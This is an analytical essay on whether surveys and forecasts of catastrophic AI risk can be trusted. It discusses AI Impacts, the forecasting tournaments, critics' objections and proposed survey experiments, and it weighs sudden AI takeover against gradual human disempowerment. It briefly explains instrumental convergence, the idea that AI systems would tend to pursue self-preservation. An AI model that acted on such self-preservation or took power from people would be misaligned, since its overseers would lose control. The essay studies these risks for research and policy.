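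Only 21% of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. People less familiar with it were more likely to think others overstated catastrophic risk. People less familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, were also more likely to agree that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI system (41%, compared with 15% of those who knew the term).

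Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the influence could run the other way. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23 squared). Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear effect on their views. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so he could easily have missed a modest effect.

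The four safety concepts on Field's questionnaire concern the goals of AI systems or how to control them. An estimate of gradual disempowerment also depends on labour markets, taxation and political institutions, which none of the concepts cover. When Field asked about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that it comes from rogue AI rather than from structural harms that accumulate slowly. Someone unfamiliar with the four concepts could still know a lot about those harms.

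For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, asking each to name in their own words the one thing about AI that worried them most. Of the 3,718 who wrote a response, 3.4% named existential risk and 10.6% named malicious use, the most common answer. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as experts with special insight into the future, which they think hides uncertainty and diversity of opinion.

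Their 3% is compatible with a median risk of 5%, because a researcher who is nearly certain that deepfakes will damage the next election, and gives extinction a 5% chance, could sensibly name deepfakes. Open answers also have to be sorted, which brings back the problem of categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "power concentration" (3.9%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate from existential risk, and so were the categories for jobs, overuse and missing human oversight. An answer about gradual disempowerment could have been put in any of these.

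The two teams also count participation differently. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Grace puts the rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 answers analysed. By either count, more than nine in ten of those invited are missing from the results.

Opinion may also have changed since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much to measure the change precisely.

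Agreement between sources can also mislead if they all draw on the same published numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. These answers probably reflect the models' training data, including earlier expert surveys, so they amount to far fewer than 241 independent opinions. People read surveys too, but nobody knows how much this affects their answers.

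### What a track record can show

The Forecasting Research Institute organised the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to find out whether discussion would bring forecasters' estimates closer together. Superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones, but still disagreed at the end. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%.

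Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all subjects the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, so their short-term record doesn't show which group to trust about extinction.

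The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 may have made a similar mistake. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, by about 2045. In October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical manuscripts by an AI model. If even a few of them meet that standard, AI reached it nearly two decades before the forecast's midpoint. That would be a reason to doubt that researchers' familiarity with AI makes them good at predicting its pace, though one early result doesn't refute a forecast that allowed for a wide range of dates.

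Their forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. The combined forecast gives an even chance that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but doesn't give an even chance that they can do every *occupation* until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, a gap of 69 years is hard to defend. The answers also varied with how the question was asked. For the question about tasks, respondents who named the year for a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, while those who named the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

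Forecasters who underestimate the pace of AI progress may also underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Someone who accepts the median expert's figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, but raises the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 60%, should raise their estimate of the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe by 2100 from 4.4% to 6.8%. But the expert's figures depend on how governments, companies and AI systems would behave in conditions that have never existed, and a record of predicting test scores is very little evidence of an ability to predict that behaviour.

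These probabilities also cannot be checked against experience in the usual way. Forecasters can test whether their 10% predictions are well calibrated by making hundreds of them and checking whether about a tenth come true, but there is no such series for human extinction. Suppose one person puts the risk by 2100 at 5% and another at 50%. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. If people are still alive, that favours the first person's estimate by 0.95 to 0.50, or 1.9 to 1. This is slightly weaker evidence than a single toss landing heads gives that a coin is two-headed rather than fair.

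Gradual disempowerment leaves people alive, but they may never agree that it has happened, as in part 1 of "What failure looks like". They would also have to judge whether the loss of power was permanent, which they cannot establish by observation on any particular date.

### Guesses without a mechanism

Scientific American reports more basic objections to AI Impacts' survey from two researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and notes that nobody asks them to support their predictions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey emphasised human extinction without specifying a mechanism. He thinks such vague ideas distract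 from urgent existing problems.

Dietterich also objects that some questions make respondents assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, so almost any answer can support alarming conclusions. The question about long-run effects does require this assumption, but the three questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment do not, and they produced higher means.

Van Erven's criticism is harder to answer. Grace acknowledges in the *FAQ* that it's unclear which extremely bad outcomes respondents have in mind. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. The 5% could therefore refer mostly to sudden takeovers, mostly to gradual disempowerment, or to different things for different people.

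Asking for a mechanism would make the answers clearer, but not necessarily more accurate. Carlsmith's explicit chain of premises still gave estimates from about 0.1% to about 40%, depending on how optimistic the values assigned to the premises were. Even people who publish such numbers often have little confidence in them. Christiano said his own percentages were precise to only half a significant figure, and Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton called estimates like his own 10–20% a wild guess.

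Grace defends the survey on more modest grounds. Even rough guesses can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. A government deciding whether to hurry or restrain a technology also has to guess how large the benefits and harms will be, and Grace prefers the explicit guesses of many well-informed people to the implicit guesses of a few officials. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and thinks the right response is often more dedicated analysis.

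Giving numbers can also reveal disagreements hidden by vague wording. Two researchers can agree that gradual disempowerment is "a serious possibility" when one means 1% and the other 25%. Once they state their numbers, they can ask which premise they disagree on. Wiblin questioned Duvenaud about his probability of doom in this way, and the exchange showed that much of any disagreement about the number could be about values rather than about AI.

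How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A commenter under Hanania's article argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, since either is far too high. That seems right for deciding whether to take the danger seriously. It is less persuasive for dividing a limited budget between preventing takeovers and preserving human influence, because an eightfold difference in one risk could reverse the priorities.

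Another commenter pointed out that some forecasters may give low estimates because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Citing those estimates as a reason not to regulate would then be circular. Asking forecasters for separate probabilities with and without regulation would show how much their estimates depend on it.

### Tests that would help

Researchers can check whether estimates are consistent and whether the beliefs behind them lead to correct predictions, but they can't test the estimates against a record of many AI catastrophes.

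Researchers could test for partition dependence by giving randomly chosen groups different lists of scenarios. One group would see a single option for gradual loss of human influence, and another would see separate options for losses through the economy, the state and culture. The three options together would have to cover exactly the same futures as the single one. If the second group's three average shares add up to much more than the first group's single share, the list has changed the result. A third group could describe its own scenarios before seeing any list, which would show what the prepared options leave out.

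Such an experiment needs more people than Clarke's survey had. If shares have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two lists at the 5% significance level requires about 140 people per list. With Clarke's 75 respondents split in half, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. AI Impacts already randomises its wordings among more than a thousand people, so it could run this test without changing how it recruits.

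Asking for probabilities in time order would deal with competing risks. For each period, a respondent would estimate the chance of a sudden catastrophe and of an irreversible gradual failure, supposing that neither had happened earlier. Here is an invented example:

| Period | Sudden, if neither has happened yet | Gradual, if neither has happened yet | Unconditional: sudden | Unconditional: gradual | Neither so far |
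|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2035 | 8% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 90% |
| 2036–2050 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 72% |
| 2051–2100 | 5% | 20% | 3.6% | 14.4% | 54% |
| Total | | | 20.6% | 25.4% | 54% |

This respondent gives gradual failure a 20% share of catastrophes up to 2035, but a 55% share of those up to 2100. Researchers could ask a second random group directly for the totals in 2100. If its members typically gave gradual failure only 10%, at least one way of asking would be misleading, and respondents could see which of their assumptions conflicted. The time-ordered version also shows whether someone gives gradual failure a small share because they think it unlikely or because they expect a sudden catastrophe to come first.

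The third test would be to collect forecasts of early signs that people are losing influence. Candidates include labour's share of national income, the share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages, how often officials overrule AI recommendations, and how long a company or ministry could operate without its AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks one such question, about how many large economies will be authoritarian in 2040.

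A sign is informative only if people who expect gradual failure predict something different about it from people who don't, and both should state their predictions in advance. Suppose someone gives gradual failure a 20% chance. They think labour's share of income has an 80% chance of falling below 45% by 2035 if such a failure is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the share falls that far, their probability of gradual failure should rise to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or about 33%. If it doesn't, their probability should drop to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 8%. Neither result would test whether the failure would be permanent. The fall might also frighten governments into protecting people's influence, so a correct warning could be followed by a good outcome.

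Some signs have no official statistic, so forecasters need someone to judge what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, has used its own members as judges. It asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most resembled a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23%. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario and later corrected it. The expected share can differ from the probability, because an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" while being certain that they would be wrong.
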